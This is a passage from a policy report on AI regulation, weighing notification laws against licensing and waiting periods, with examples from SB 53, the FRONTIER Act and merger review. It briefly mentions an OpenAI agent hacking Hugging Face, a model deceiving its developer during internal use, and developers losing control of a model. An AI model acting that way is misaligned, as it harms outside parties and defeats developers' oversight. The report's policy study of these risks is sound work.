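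Other research supports the general finding, with some exceptions. Many researchers have found that encouraging people to change their own behaviour can reduce their support for climate policy, according to a review by Raimi (2022). A Swiss study by Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, listed among the publications of NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, found that voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure to regulate what companies do abroad. But two 2019 studies found that announcements of better corporate practices could increase public support for laws requiring those practices, though the effects depended on people's politics. This may be because the announcements showed people there was a problem to regulate.

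### How far the results carry over to AI

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on AI, which would tell some participants about a notification law before asking whether they wanted licensing. The climate results are the best evidence available, but notification differs from a nudge in ways that could make the effect smaller.

The most important difference is that a notification law produces information. A report on a dangerous model might well persuade people that licensing is needed, while a default energy plan produces no such evidence for a carbon tax. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people read about the policies, so they could detect initial relief but not the effect of alarming reports a year later.

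A carbon tax also raises the price of heating and transport, so voters have a personal reason to hope that a cheaper policy will be enough. Licensing would first affect a few very large companies, and most voters would barely notice the cost. The climate experiments give only mixed support to the idea that this difference matters. In the last experiment, making the tax look less costly raised support for it to 73% despite the nudge, but in an earlier experiment, spelling out the tax's costs did not clearly increase the nudge's effect.

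What people believe about the weak law also matters. Raimi advises campaigners to describe the effects of small actions accurately and present them as steps toward a larger goal. Some of the politicians behind notification laws have done roughly that. According to ARI, Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough." A legislator who hears this from the governor who signed the law is less likely to think that California has dealt with the problem.

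Public demand for regulation hasn't disappeared. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, when SB 53 had been in force for almost six months. The poll found overwhelming support for AI regulation regardless of party. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

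These surveys are weak evidence against the idea that notification laws relieve pressure for regulation, because support might have been even higher without the new laws. Most Americans have also probably never heard of SB 53, and a law can't satisfy people who don't know it exists. If the effect is real in AI, it is more likely to show up among legislators and campaigners, who know what has passed and have limited time for the next bill.

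### How much lost pressure would cancel the benefit

A weak law could reduce the demand for strong rules and still be worth having. In the invented example of the dangerous model, each percentage point added to the chance of timely action is worth $140 million, so a reporting law that costs $1 billion pays for itself if it raises that chance by slightly more than seven points.

Suppose that without the law there is a 30% chance that the danger would come to light in time, and a 50% chance that the legislature would then act, so the overall chance of timely action is 15%. Reporting raises the chance of discovery to 90% but makes the legislature less willing to act. If willingness falls by the same proportion as in the worst of the climate experiments, where support dropped from 45% to 26%, the chance that the legislature acts falls from 50% to about 29%. The overall chance of timely action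 is then 26%, or 11 points higher than without the law. That gain is worth about $1.5 billion, which is still more than the law costs.

Now suppose the danger already had a 70% chance of coming to light without reporting. The law then lowers the overall chance of timely action from 35% to 26%. Expected damage rises by about $1.3 billion, and society also pays $1 billion for the law.

The critics' case is therefore stronger for dangers that would become public anyway. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face published a report of the attack five days before OpenAI did. There is a better case for requiring notification of dangers inside a company, such as a model that deceives its developer during internal use, because there may be no outside victim to report them.

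### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is the most obvious real case of a weak law following a strong bill. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* lists the provisions dropped between the two, including prohibitions on deployment, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board, and describes them as "politically rejected".

The order of events in California counts against the simple view that notification laws replace stricter ones. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the weaker law can't have caused the stronger one to fail. In 2025, Californians who wanted SB 1047 could choose only SB 53 or nothing, unless they could have persuaded the governor to change his mind. SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, but it wasn't a licensing law, because developers would not have needed approval for each model.

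A critic could answer that SB 53 prevented a second attempt at SB 1047. That is possible, but no one can observe what California would have done without SB 53.

New York provides better evidence for the critics. In November 2025 ARI cited the RAISE Act, as the legislature had passed it, as a model of what SB 53 lacked. That version required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final version, which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, followed SB 53 instead and dropped the prohibition. This time the stronger bill was still pending when SB 53 became law, so Hochul, who wanted something milder, had an existing text to copy.

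SB 53 probably had some effect on the outcome, because a law in the country's largest technology state gave companies a good argument for uniformity. But even here it may have made little difference, since Hochul could have vetoed the original bill, as Newsom had done with SB 1047, or negotiated a weaker text without SB 53 as a model.

Illinois, by contrast, has enacted a requirement for outside audits. ARI attributes the audit bills in Illinois and Michigan to the lack of verification in laws like SB 53. A legislature can evidently treat a weak law as unfinished, although audits are much easier for companies to accept than a ban on release. The provisions of SB 1047 that have since returned are about obtaining information, while the prohibition on dangerous releases has now failed in two states.

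### When companies support a weak law

Brennan and colleagues see strategic support as a standard lobbying technique and cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019 campaigners were calling for bans on its use in sensitive areas such as policing. Several technology companies stopped opposing regulation and began to support a mild form of it. Washington State eventually passed a law, backed by Microsoft, that provided for optional audits and consultation. Many campaigners had wanted to ban police use altogether.

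Supporting a reporting law can make sense for a company even if it isn't certain that doing so will prevent a stricter law. Suppose a strict law would cost the company $2 billion and has a 30% chance of passing. If supporting a reporting law that costs it $10 million lowers that chance to 20%, the strict law's expected cost to the company falls by $200 million.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) develops a related argument using a mathematical model of a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. When there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to prevent public regulation, and the activists boycott it to make public regulation more likely. Without a regulator, the company would be better off if it couldn't regulate itself, because the prospect of self-regulation encourages the activists to continue their boycott.

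If companies regulate themselves because they fear regulation, they should lose interest when the threat recedes. Brennan and colleagues describe something close to this in AI. In 2023, when strict rules seemed possible, AI companies insisted they favoured regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress it was "essential". Fifteen months later he was lobbying against SB 1047, and by 2025, under an administration hostile to regulation, OpenAI was proposing that any federal requirements be voluntary.

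Anthropic fits the theory less well. In August 2024 Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and a year later the company endorsed SB 53. If Anthropic had wanted the weaker bill only to block the stronger one, it would have had no reason to speak in favour of SB 1047. Its earlier requests for amendments did help make SB 1047 milder, so a sceptic can still see some strategy in its behaviour. But it endorsed SB 53 almost a year after SB 1047 had failed, too late to help defeat that bill.

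The companies' motives may matter less than this argument suggests. A company can support a reporting law for selfish reasons and still be wrong about what will follow, for example if the first reports alarm the legislature. The companies know the politics well, so their support deserves some weight as a sign of what they expect. But they could also support reporting because it is cheap, and would accept it whatever came next.

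### Federal preemption

Displacement is the most serious of the four objections, because Congress could make it happen with a single clause. ARI explains that a weak law does more harm at the federal level because it is harder to fix. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can amend SB 53 if it proves inadequate, but updating a federal law can take years even when people agree that the update is necessary. If Congress copied SB 53 and prevented the states from adding to it, every gap in the law would extend to the whole country.

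Two federal proposals from 2026 show that notification could soon take the place of some state regulation. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have displaced state rules on AI development in general but left states free to regulate how AI is used. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four other members from both parties, turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed its preemption clause. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting.

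The three areas cover most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted, and the sponsors' summary lists all three states' laws among those the Act would override. Besides audits, the auditing area includes any catastrophic-risk requirement that a developer obtain "registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with training or releasing a model. That wording would cover a state licensing law.

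| Law that a state might pass in 2028 | Probable result under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Developers must report a loss of control to a state agency | Barred |
| Developers must have a yearly outside safety audit | Barred |
| Developers need a state licence, based on catastrophic risk, to release a model | Barred |
| Developers must notify the state of a release and then wait 60 days | The duty to notify is barred, so nothing would start the 60 days |
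| Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Uncertain |
| Hospitals must meet certain conditions when they use AI | Allowed, if developers get no new duties over training or release |
| AI services must verify the age of their users to protect children | Allowed |

The preemption clause doesn't obviously reach a prohibition like the one in SB 1047, which isn't a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. But in its list of powers that states keep, the bill lets them regulate companies that use AI only if the rules put no substantive obligations on developers over training or release. A court would have to decide whether the prohibition survived.

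The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would especially weaken the theory that notification grows into something stronger. That growth has so far come from states adding to what other states had done. The Act would end that process for rules on catastrophic risk, and only Congress could then take the next step. The clause also does not make preemption conditional on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal disclosure requirements, for instance because they compelled companies to speak, the states might still be unable to enforce their own.

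The FRONTIER Act, however, is stronger than the federal law that Brennan and colleagues feared. It would require yearly audits, let an official set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These provisions address three of the four gaps that ARI found in SB 53. The fourth is only partly closed, because the official could raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the law but could not lower it. No state law has anything like the emergency power, so a state that lost its reporting law would gain a different kind of protection in return.

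Supporters of notification do not have to defend preemption. Winter and Bullock, who opposed the 2025 ban on state laws, hold a view of preemption close to that of Brennan and colleagues, although Winter and Bullock want much less regulation for now. Congress can also require reports without limiting the states at all, and the bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force.

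## The view that notification should be the end point

Opponents of licensing would call it a success if a reporting law satisfied the public and no licensing agency was ever created. Some of them think a reporting law is a good place to stop, at least while AI is changing so quickly. Others would prefer not to have one, because they expect any office that learns to examine models to end up deciding which ones companies may release.

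### Transparency without approval

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for rules they could both support. Their proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), has four parts:

1. Companies tell the public when a model in development first reaches a major new capability, as their own safety plans define it.
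2. They publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
3. They publish their safety cases, with sensitive details removed.
4. The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks.

Outside scientists would read and criticize the safety cases, but no regulator would have to approve them. The first part calls for earlier notice than SB 53 does. If the imagined company's model showed a major new capability in May, the public would hear about it that month instead of on 1 September.

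Ball and Kokotajlo argued that people who don't know what companies are building may pass ill-informed laws, or pass none when they should. They also worried that only a company and a few senior officials might know about a very powerful system. Confidential notification would not address the second worry, so they wanted the information made public. The two had disagreed about SB 1047 and still did, so their proposal shows where their views overlapped and doesn't commit either of them to treating it as the end point.

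John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, defends the state laws on similar grounds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that detailed rules can't keep up with. A law that prescribes particular safety tests may be out of date within a year, but a duty to publish whatever tests a company runs can remain unchanged as the tests improve.

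Bailey, however, had already asked for more than notification. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (July 2026), he called for independent audits, government access to models before release, and a "response ladder" that assigns a predefined action to each level of risk. He wrote that early access should not mean officials "seizing control of releases", but he did not list the actions on the ladder. If one of them were an order to hold back a model, the government would have an objection power.

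Ball has moved in the same direction. By June 2026, according to SmarterX, he wanted government-certified independent auditors to check each company against its own safety framework. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports, so he now has an interest in the outcome. Bailey and Ball both want more than reporting, but neither proposes requiring companies to get a licence for each release.

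The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* comes closer to defending disclosure alone. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, prefers SB 53 to an approval system because experts have not agreed on what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model. It expects the reports to give legislators the information they need to refine the law.

The Reason Foundation has two worries about SB 53. The first is that the computing threshold will become outdated. The foundation says that training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in four years, and the law would not cover it. The second worry is that companies will file routine summaries every quarter, even when nothing has changed, and that nobody will learn anything from them. Reason thinks this could push legislators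 toward "heavier tools", whereas Brennan and colleagues fear that empty paperwork will reassure them. If Reason is right, people who want regulation to stop at reporting should want a well-staffed office that reads the reports.

### Deciding what needs a licence

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They asked whether complying with each is technically possible and whether the government could run it, and they found problems with all four.

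| Tool | Technical problem | Institutional problem | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | An agency needs experts to identify and verify what matters | May defeat its own purpose or burden some companies unfairly |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Large numbers of filings, evasion, coordination between agencies | May undermine independent evaluation |
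| Licensing | Standards are hard to write without knowing how people will use a model | Supervision and enforcement | May protect established companies from competition |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors must remain independent | High cost |

Guha and colleagues advise against rushing into heavy regulation or creating a new AI super-agency. They recommend measures to inform the government of emerging risks, such as reports of harmful incidents. They also find problems with disclosure and registration. But mistakes do more harm under licensing. If a reporting law covers a harmless model by mistake, the company has to file an unnecessary report, whereas a licensing law would stop it from selling the model until an official approved it.

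Such mistakes are likely because nobody has found a good legal definition of a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that counting training operations can miss capable models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but OpenAI had almost certainly used too little computing power to train it for SB 1047 to apply. The counting is also difficult, because legislators would have to decide, for example, whether to include the computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run.

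A law could instead require a licence for any model with a named dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would then have a reason not to look for the property. They would rather regulate companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models and is easier for legislators to understand.

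Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, but their solution weakens the objection to licensing, because a state could license AI companies much as it licenses banks. But a company licence would not settle which new models and updates need separate approval, so a regulator that wanted to review releases would face the problem of definition again.

### Standards and competition

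A licensing authority also has to know what companies must prove. Smith (2024) favours licensing, but conceded in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the science of evaluating models was in its infancy and that the federal government lacked expertise. More than two years later, Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew what a company had to do to satisfy the officials who were then restricting new models, not even the officials themselves.

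Without a standard for judging whether a model is dangerous, a licensing authority must either approve every complete application or rely on its officials' instincts. That is a good reason not to introduce licensing yet. But standards can improve, and Bailey says that Anthropic and three other companies have drafted a way to score model risks, similar to the scores that security experts give to software flaws. The lack of standards also makes notification less useful, because officials who can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one will have trouble interpreting the reports they receive.

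The effect on competition depends on who needs a licence. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 0.2% of annual revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion, and 20% from one that brings in $100 million. Smith, too, warned that complicated rules could keep a handful of companies dominant. But Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms developing frontier models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A high threshold for requiring a licence would spare most start-ups and mainly burden a company about to join the leaders.

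Delay may matter more than the application fee. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that developers depend on the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts six months, a two-month review takes up a third of it. An established company can earn money from its older products during the review, but a newcomer with a single model may not survive the wait.

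### Constitutional limits

American courts are suspicious of prior restraint, the requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licence to release it could be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss the nearest precedent, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Its inventor, Bernstein, argued that the licensing requirement in arms-export rules stopped him from teaching and publishing his own work. A district court agreed that software could be speech. By Mark and Scher's account, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. The case left no binding precedent.

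Mark and Scher support requiring government approval for model releases and think that courts would probably allow it. They argue that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it protected more than the algorithms, they expect courts to treat approval as an administrative restraint, which is easier to justify than a ban on publishing. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

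Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle. A federal agency would need a new statute, since courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. The executive order of June 2026 disclaims licensing, and Just Security, a legal and policy publication, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without some statutory authority. Mark and Scher also worry that, even with a statute, the ordinary rulemaking process would be too slow for AI.

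The constitutional argument therefore shows that licensing carries legal risk, not that it is impossible. Reporting laws carry some risk too, because a company can challenge them as compelled speech.

### Power in the executive

An official who can delay a release might use that power to win concessions unrelated to safety. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) praised the June order for rejecting mandatory licensing. But he warned that even its voluntary review process could become a gatekeeping regime in practice, favour established companies, and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

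The federal government began restricting new models within weeks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, described the resulting framework as "voluntary" in name only.

These events support the fear of executive power, but supporters of licensing can also cite them. The government acted without a licensing statute, so the lack of one did not protect the companies. A statute could set published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Bailey opposes official control of releases but also asks for clear rules on who decides, on what evidence, with what notice and with what recourse. A company that expects the government to interfere anyway might prefer a licensing law to private phone calls from officials.

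### When it pays to wait

A more general argument against legislating comes from finance, where a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators have a similar option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Passing a law too early reduces that flexibility, and the law's supporters should count this loss among its disadvantages.

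Rinehart doesn't think waiting leaves the public unprotected. He points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products. Guha and colleagues offer a case in which waiting worked. In 2010, a breakthrough in synthetic biology led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would build bioweapons, but the predicted disasters did not happen.

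Winter and Bullock use the same option value theory for the opposite purpose, to justify reporting duties now. The two sides make different assumptions about the harm that happens during the wait and how fast a government can respond.

The earlier invented example assumed a 20% chance of $100 billion in damage and a $30 billion cost of regulation. A perfect reporting law that officials acted on reduced the expected loss to $7 billion, including the cost of the law. Suppose instead that the government passes no law and regulates only after the first accident.

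| If the model is dangerous | Damage before rules take effect | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The first accident is small and officials act immediately | $2 billion | $6.4 billion |
| The first accident is small but officials need time to prepare | $60 billion | $18 billion |
| The first accident does all the damage | $100 billion | $20 billion |

In the first row, Rinehart is right. Waiting costs slightly less than the reporting law because the accident provides the same information more cheaply. Waiting is better whenever the damage before the rules take effect is below $5 billion. In the other two rows, waiting is far worse, either because the government is slow or because the harm is already done.

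The evidence on speed supports Winter and Bullock. Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. An agency can't quickly hire experts who have mostly gone elsewhere. Bailey also thinks capacity becomes more expensive to build with every delay.

There is less evidence on whether early accidents will be small, and people's answers depend largely on how dangerous they think AI is. Rinehart writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. But if the danger first appears inside a company, officials can detect it only if somebody tells them, so his argument gives some support to a reporting duty.

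### The fear that officials will use what they build

The remaining objection to notification is that a government office that receives reports will want to test models, and once a test finds something worrying, it will want the power to stop a release. People who make this argument would limit government to enforcing existing law and encouraging voluntary standards, an approach Bullock identifies with the slogan "permissionless innovation". Some of them welcome arrangements that companies join freely. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways and a path toward self-regulation.

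People who think notification should be the end point cite encryption as one precedent. Neely (2026), in *AI regulation*, summarises an account by the technology writer Steven Sinofsky in which governments repeatedly tried to control encryption and then abused the controls. Bernstein's dispute over his encryption system, Snuffle, shows how weapons rules could apply to an academic's own research. But those rules required a licence from the start, so the case is better evidence that licensing can spread to new subjects than that reporting turns into licensing.

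One reply is Bullock's warning about unprepared governments regulating in a panic. On this view, officials without good tools will still regulate, using whatever they have. The events of June 2026 fit his reply fairly well, since the government restricted models before it had finished its voluntary framework and, in Bailey's judgment, without a reliable way to measure their risks. But an office with more expertise might regulate more often as well as more precisely, and Bullock's reply deals mainly with precision.

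People who fear that notification will grow into licensing often predict the same path as people who want it to. In June 2026, Stout warned that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping. Two days later, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) described the same order as scaffolding for a workable mandatory regime and expressed regret that the president had stopped there. Stout could likewise cite Belfield's sequence from notification to preapproval as a warning. Proof that reporting laws grow into licensing would therefore give Belfield another reason to support such laws and Stout another reason to oppose them.

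## What a waiting period would change

Belfield and Stout are arguing about a future several years away. To stop a model that a company has just reported, officials need time before its release and a legal power they can use in that time.

A waiting period is of limited use if the government can't act on what it finds. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, part of a package he unveiled in July 2026, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the most capable models at least 21 days before release. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the agency would offer guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions", but it could not delay the release or require fixes. The bill has no provision for tests that are unfinished after 21 days, so the company could presumably release the model anyway.

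Authority to restrict a model creates different problems when there is no waiting period. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models already in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office describes what followed. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The department and the company then negotiated privately for 18 days. A waiting period might have let them negotiate before anyone depended on the models.

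### How American merger review works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 gives American competition authorities time and a route to court. When one company agrees to buy another in a deal large enough for the Act to apply, both must file details of their businesses with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. They must then wait 30 days after the completed filings arrive before closing the deal.

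The two agencies first decide which of them will review the merger. As the FTC describes the process, the reviewing agency can then end the wait early, let it run out, or demand more information in a "second request". In the first two cases, the companies can close the merger. After a second request, they must substantially comply and then wait again, normally for another 30 days. For example, if the agency sends a second request on 30 March and the companies substantially comply on 1 July, the new wait would normally end on 31 July.

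A second request shifts the time pressure from the agency to the companies. During the first 30 days, a slow agency loses its chance to act before the merger. After a second request, any delay in answering prolongs the companies' wait, so they have good reason to answer quickly and fully. *15 USC 18a* gives them some protection against endless questions by letting them ask a senior official who is not handling the enforcement decision to rule that a request is unduly burdensome. Only a court can extend the second wait unless the companies agree to more time.

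By 31 July the agency must drop the matter, settle with the companies on conditions, or ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction. It can't block the merger itself, so the companies may complete it unless a court stops them. Some companies abandon their mergers earlier, when they learn that the agency is likely to sue.

Companies that close a deal too soon face a fine for each day of the violation, which the statute originally capped at $10,000 and inflation adjustments have since raised. Warner's Secure AI Act uses a similar penalty of at least $100,000 a day for selling a model without giving the NSA access. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than half a percent of its daily revenue. The largest companies could choose to pay a fine that small instead of waiting.

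In a proposal to revise its merger filing form, the FTC (2023) explained that the waiting period lets the agencies go to court before a merger does harm, or before the companies combine their operations so thoroughly that nobody can restore competition. Publishing model weights is even harder to undo, since a court can at least order a merged company to sell off a division but can't recall copies of the weights.

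An AI law with a waiting period would also need a rule that a judge could apply to a model. When a competition agency asks for an injunction against a merger, it argues that the merger would break antitrust law, which separately bans anticompetitive mergers. The ban that New York dropped from the RAISE Act would have been a similar rule for AI models. If Congress adopted only a waiting period, officials could find something alarming during it and have no legal grounds for an injunction.

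### Longer waits for riskier work

Merger review applies the same initial waiting period to most large deals, while Britain's rules for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) vary the wait with the danger of the work. The rules cover "contained use", which means making or using GMOs behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. A laboratory assesses the risk of its own work with micro-organisms, and the precautions required determine which of four classes the work belongs to. The table follows *What work with GMOs requires notification?* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

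| Class of work | First time at the premises | Later work in the same class | If officials do nothing after acknowledging the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no or negligible risk | Notify the premises and start on acknowledgement | No notice needed | Work may start |
| 2: low risk | Notify and wait 45 days | Notify and start on acknowledgement | Work may start, after any wait |
| 3 and 4: moderate and high risk | Get written consent, with a decision due in 90 days | Get written consent, with a decision due in 45 days | Work stays forbidden |

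The scheme therefore contains notification, an objection system and licensing, and a laboratory moves between them as its work changes. HSE has 45 days to forbid a laboratory's first class 2 project, and can agree in writing to an earlier start. Before it consents to class 3 or 4 work, it must consider comments anyone sends in the first 30 days and check that the laboratory has any emergency plan it needs. It can attach conditions to its consent.

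Two further rules in *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* (2014) would be useful for AI. Under the first, if HSE requests more information about a notification, the laboratory may not start or continue the work until it has written approval. A single request can therefore turn a notification into an application for consent. HSE says most requests arise because the laboratory has left something out or explained it unclearly. The second rule requires the laboratory to report immediately any change or new information that could significantly affect the risk.

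An AI law on this pattern might require only notice for a minor update, a 45-day wait for a new frontier model, and written consent for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Assigning models to these classes would be difficult. British laboratories classify their own work, and must take advice from a genetic modification safety committee for class 2 and above, but AI developers have no comparable settled practice to draw on. They would also have an incentive, which Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about, to avoid testing for a property that would put a model in a stricter class. A rule that pauses the waiting period when an official asks a question would reduce that incentive, because a company that hadn't run the test could expect to be asked about it.

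### Ten models, nine, one or none

The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on whether the regulator can also stop a release, as an invented example shows. A developer finishes a new model every two months, starting on 1 January 2027, and notifies the regulator of each one the day it is finished. All the models have the same dangerous ability. The regulator takes six weeks to evaluate a model, so it discovers the danger on 12 February 2027. If it has no power to stop a release, the legislature starts work that day and takes 18 months to pass a law and bring it into force. The regulator then gains the power on 12 August 2028.

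| Regime | First model released | Regulator can first stop a model | Models released by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | 1 January 2027 | 12 August 2028 | 10 |
| Notice and a 45-day wait, with no objection power | 15 February 2027 | 12 August 2028 | 9 |
| Notice and an emergency power, with no wait | 1 January 2027 | 12 February 2027 | 1 |
| Notice, a 45-day wait and an objection power | Never, if the regulator objects | 12 February 2027 | 0 |

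Under notice alone, the tenth model goes on sale on 1 July 2028, six weeks before the regulator can act. Adding a waiting period without a power to object moves each release to the middle of the following month, so the tenth model would be due on 15 August, three days after the new law takes effect. The wait keeps one dangerous model in ten off the market, and only because the legislature happens to finish in time.

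The emergency power does much better, but the first model is available for six weeks before the regulator uses it. That may be tolerable if the model runs on the developer's own servers and does no serious damage by 12 February. If the developer has published the weights, the order will come too late.

Only the last regime stops every model, with three days to spare. If the evaluation took seven weeks instead of six, the wait would end on 15 February and the results would arrive on 19 February. The regulator would need a way to pause the waiting period, as a second request does in merger review. Warner's 21 days would end halfway through a six-week evaluation.

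Faster legislation would help less than one might expect. If the legislature needed only six months, the developer would still release four models under notice alone and three with the waiting period. An if-then rule of the kind Winter and Bullock favour would remove the legislative delay, because the power would already be in law when the regulator found the danger.

### The cost to safe models

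A waiting period also delays harmless models, so a fair comparison has to count what people lose when a useful product arrives late. Suppose that delaying a safe model by 45 days costs society $200 million and that releasing a dangerous one does $10 billion of damage. Suppose also, for now, that evaluators recognise every dangerous model and the regulator blocks its release.

| Dangerous models in every 100 | Damage if there is no wait | Cost of delaying the safe models | Cheaper choice |
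|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $19.8 billion | No wait |
| 2 | $20 billion | $19.6 billion | Wait, barely |
| 5 | $50 billion | $19 billion | Wait |
| 20 | $200 billion | $16 billion | Wait |

On these figures, if evaluators catch every dangerous model, the wait is worthwhile when at least one model in 51 is dangerous. If they miss half of the dangerous models, the share has to be at least about one in 26. If they catch them all but the regulator also blocks one safe model in 20, at an extra cost of $2 billion each, the break-even share rises from about 2% to 3%.

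Merger agencies can end a waiting period early. If AI regulators could do the same and release four out of five safe models after ten days, the average cost of delay would fall from $200 million to about $76 million. The wait would then break even at a rate of less than one dangerous model in 100. But regulators can safely clear models early only if they have a quick test they trust, and they may not have one for AI.

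A waiting period without a power to object delays safe models as much as one with that power, but leaves the developer free to release dangerous ones. It could still be worthwhile if banks and hospitals used the time to repair their software, or if the developer acted on private advice. But the regulator would be relying on cooperation, and a developer that cooperates would probably have waited without a law.

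Much of the waiting period may overlap with time the company would have taken before release anyway. The hypothetical company from the start of this report finishes training on 30 June and plans to release its model on 1 September. If it notifies the regulator by 18 July, a 45-day wait will end by the planned release date, and the company can do its own safety testing during the wait.

### What officials can know at each stage

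Legislators could also make companies wait before they train a model or before they use it themselves. A wait before training gives officials the earliest warning but the least evidence, because there is no model to test yet. Officials can examine the planned amount of computation, the security of the weights and the behaviour of the developer's previous model. If they object, they have to base the objection on a forecast of what the new model will do or on faults in the developer's precautions.

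*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a detailed design that deliberately leaves training alone. If each test interrupted training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. Researchers would also keep improving their methods during the interruption, so progress could jump when training resumed. This second problem applies to Anthropic's latest delay, which puts off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while the company's other research continues. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident prompted the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that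 it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Once the model exists, evaluators can measure what it can do. A wait at this point, before the developer uses the model internally, covers dangers that a wait before release would miss. Long before release, engineers may use a new model to help build its successor. Someone could also steal the weights, or the developer could lose control of the model.

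Under annawang's design, the developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights that identifies that version. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90, because some faults take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model works on a long task. The rule would apply to a model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

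Officials can draw on the most evidence at the time of release, including what the developer has learned from using the model for weeks or months. They still can't observe what millions of customers will try to do with it. But if the developer plans to publish the weights, release is the last moment when an objection is worth making.

The best time for a waiting period depends on the danger. If the main worry is that criminals will misuse a model, a wait before release covers most of the risk and gives officials the best evidence. If the worry is that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can supervise, the wait has to come before internal use.

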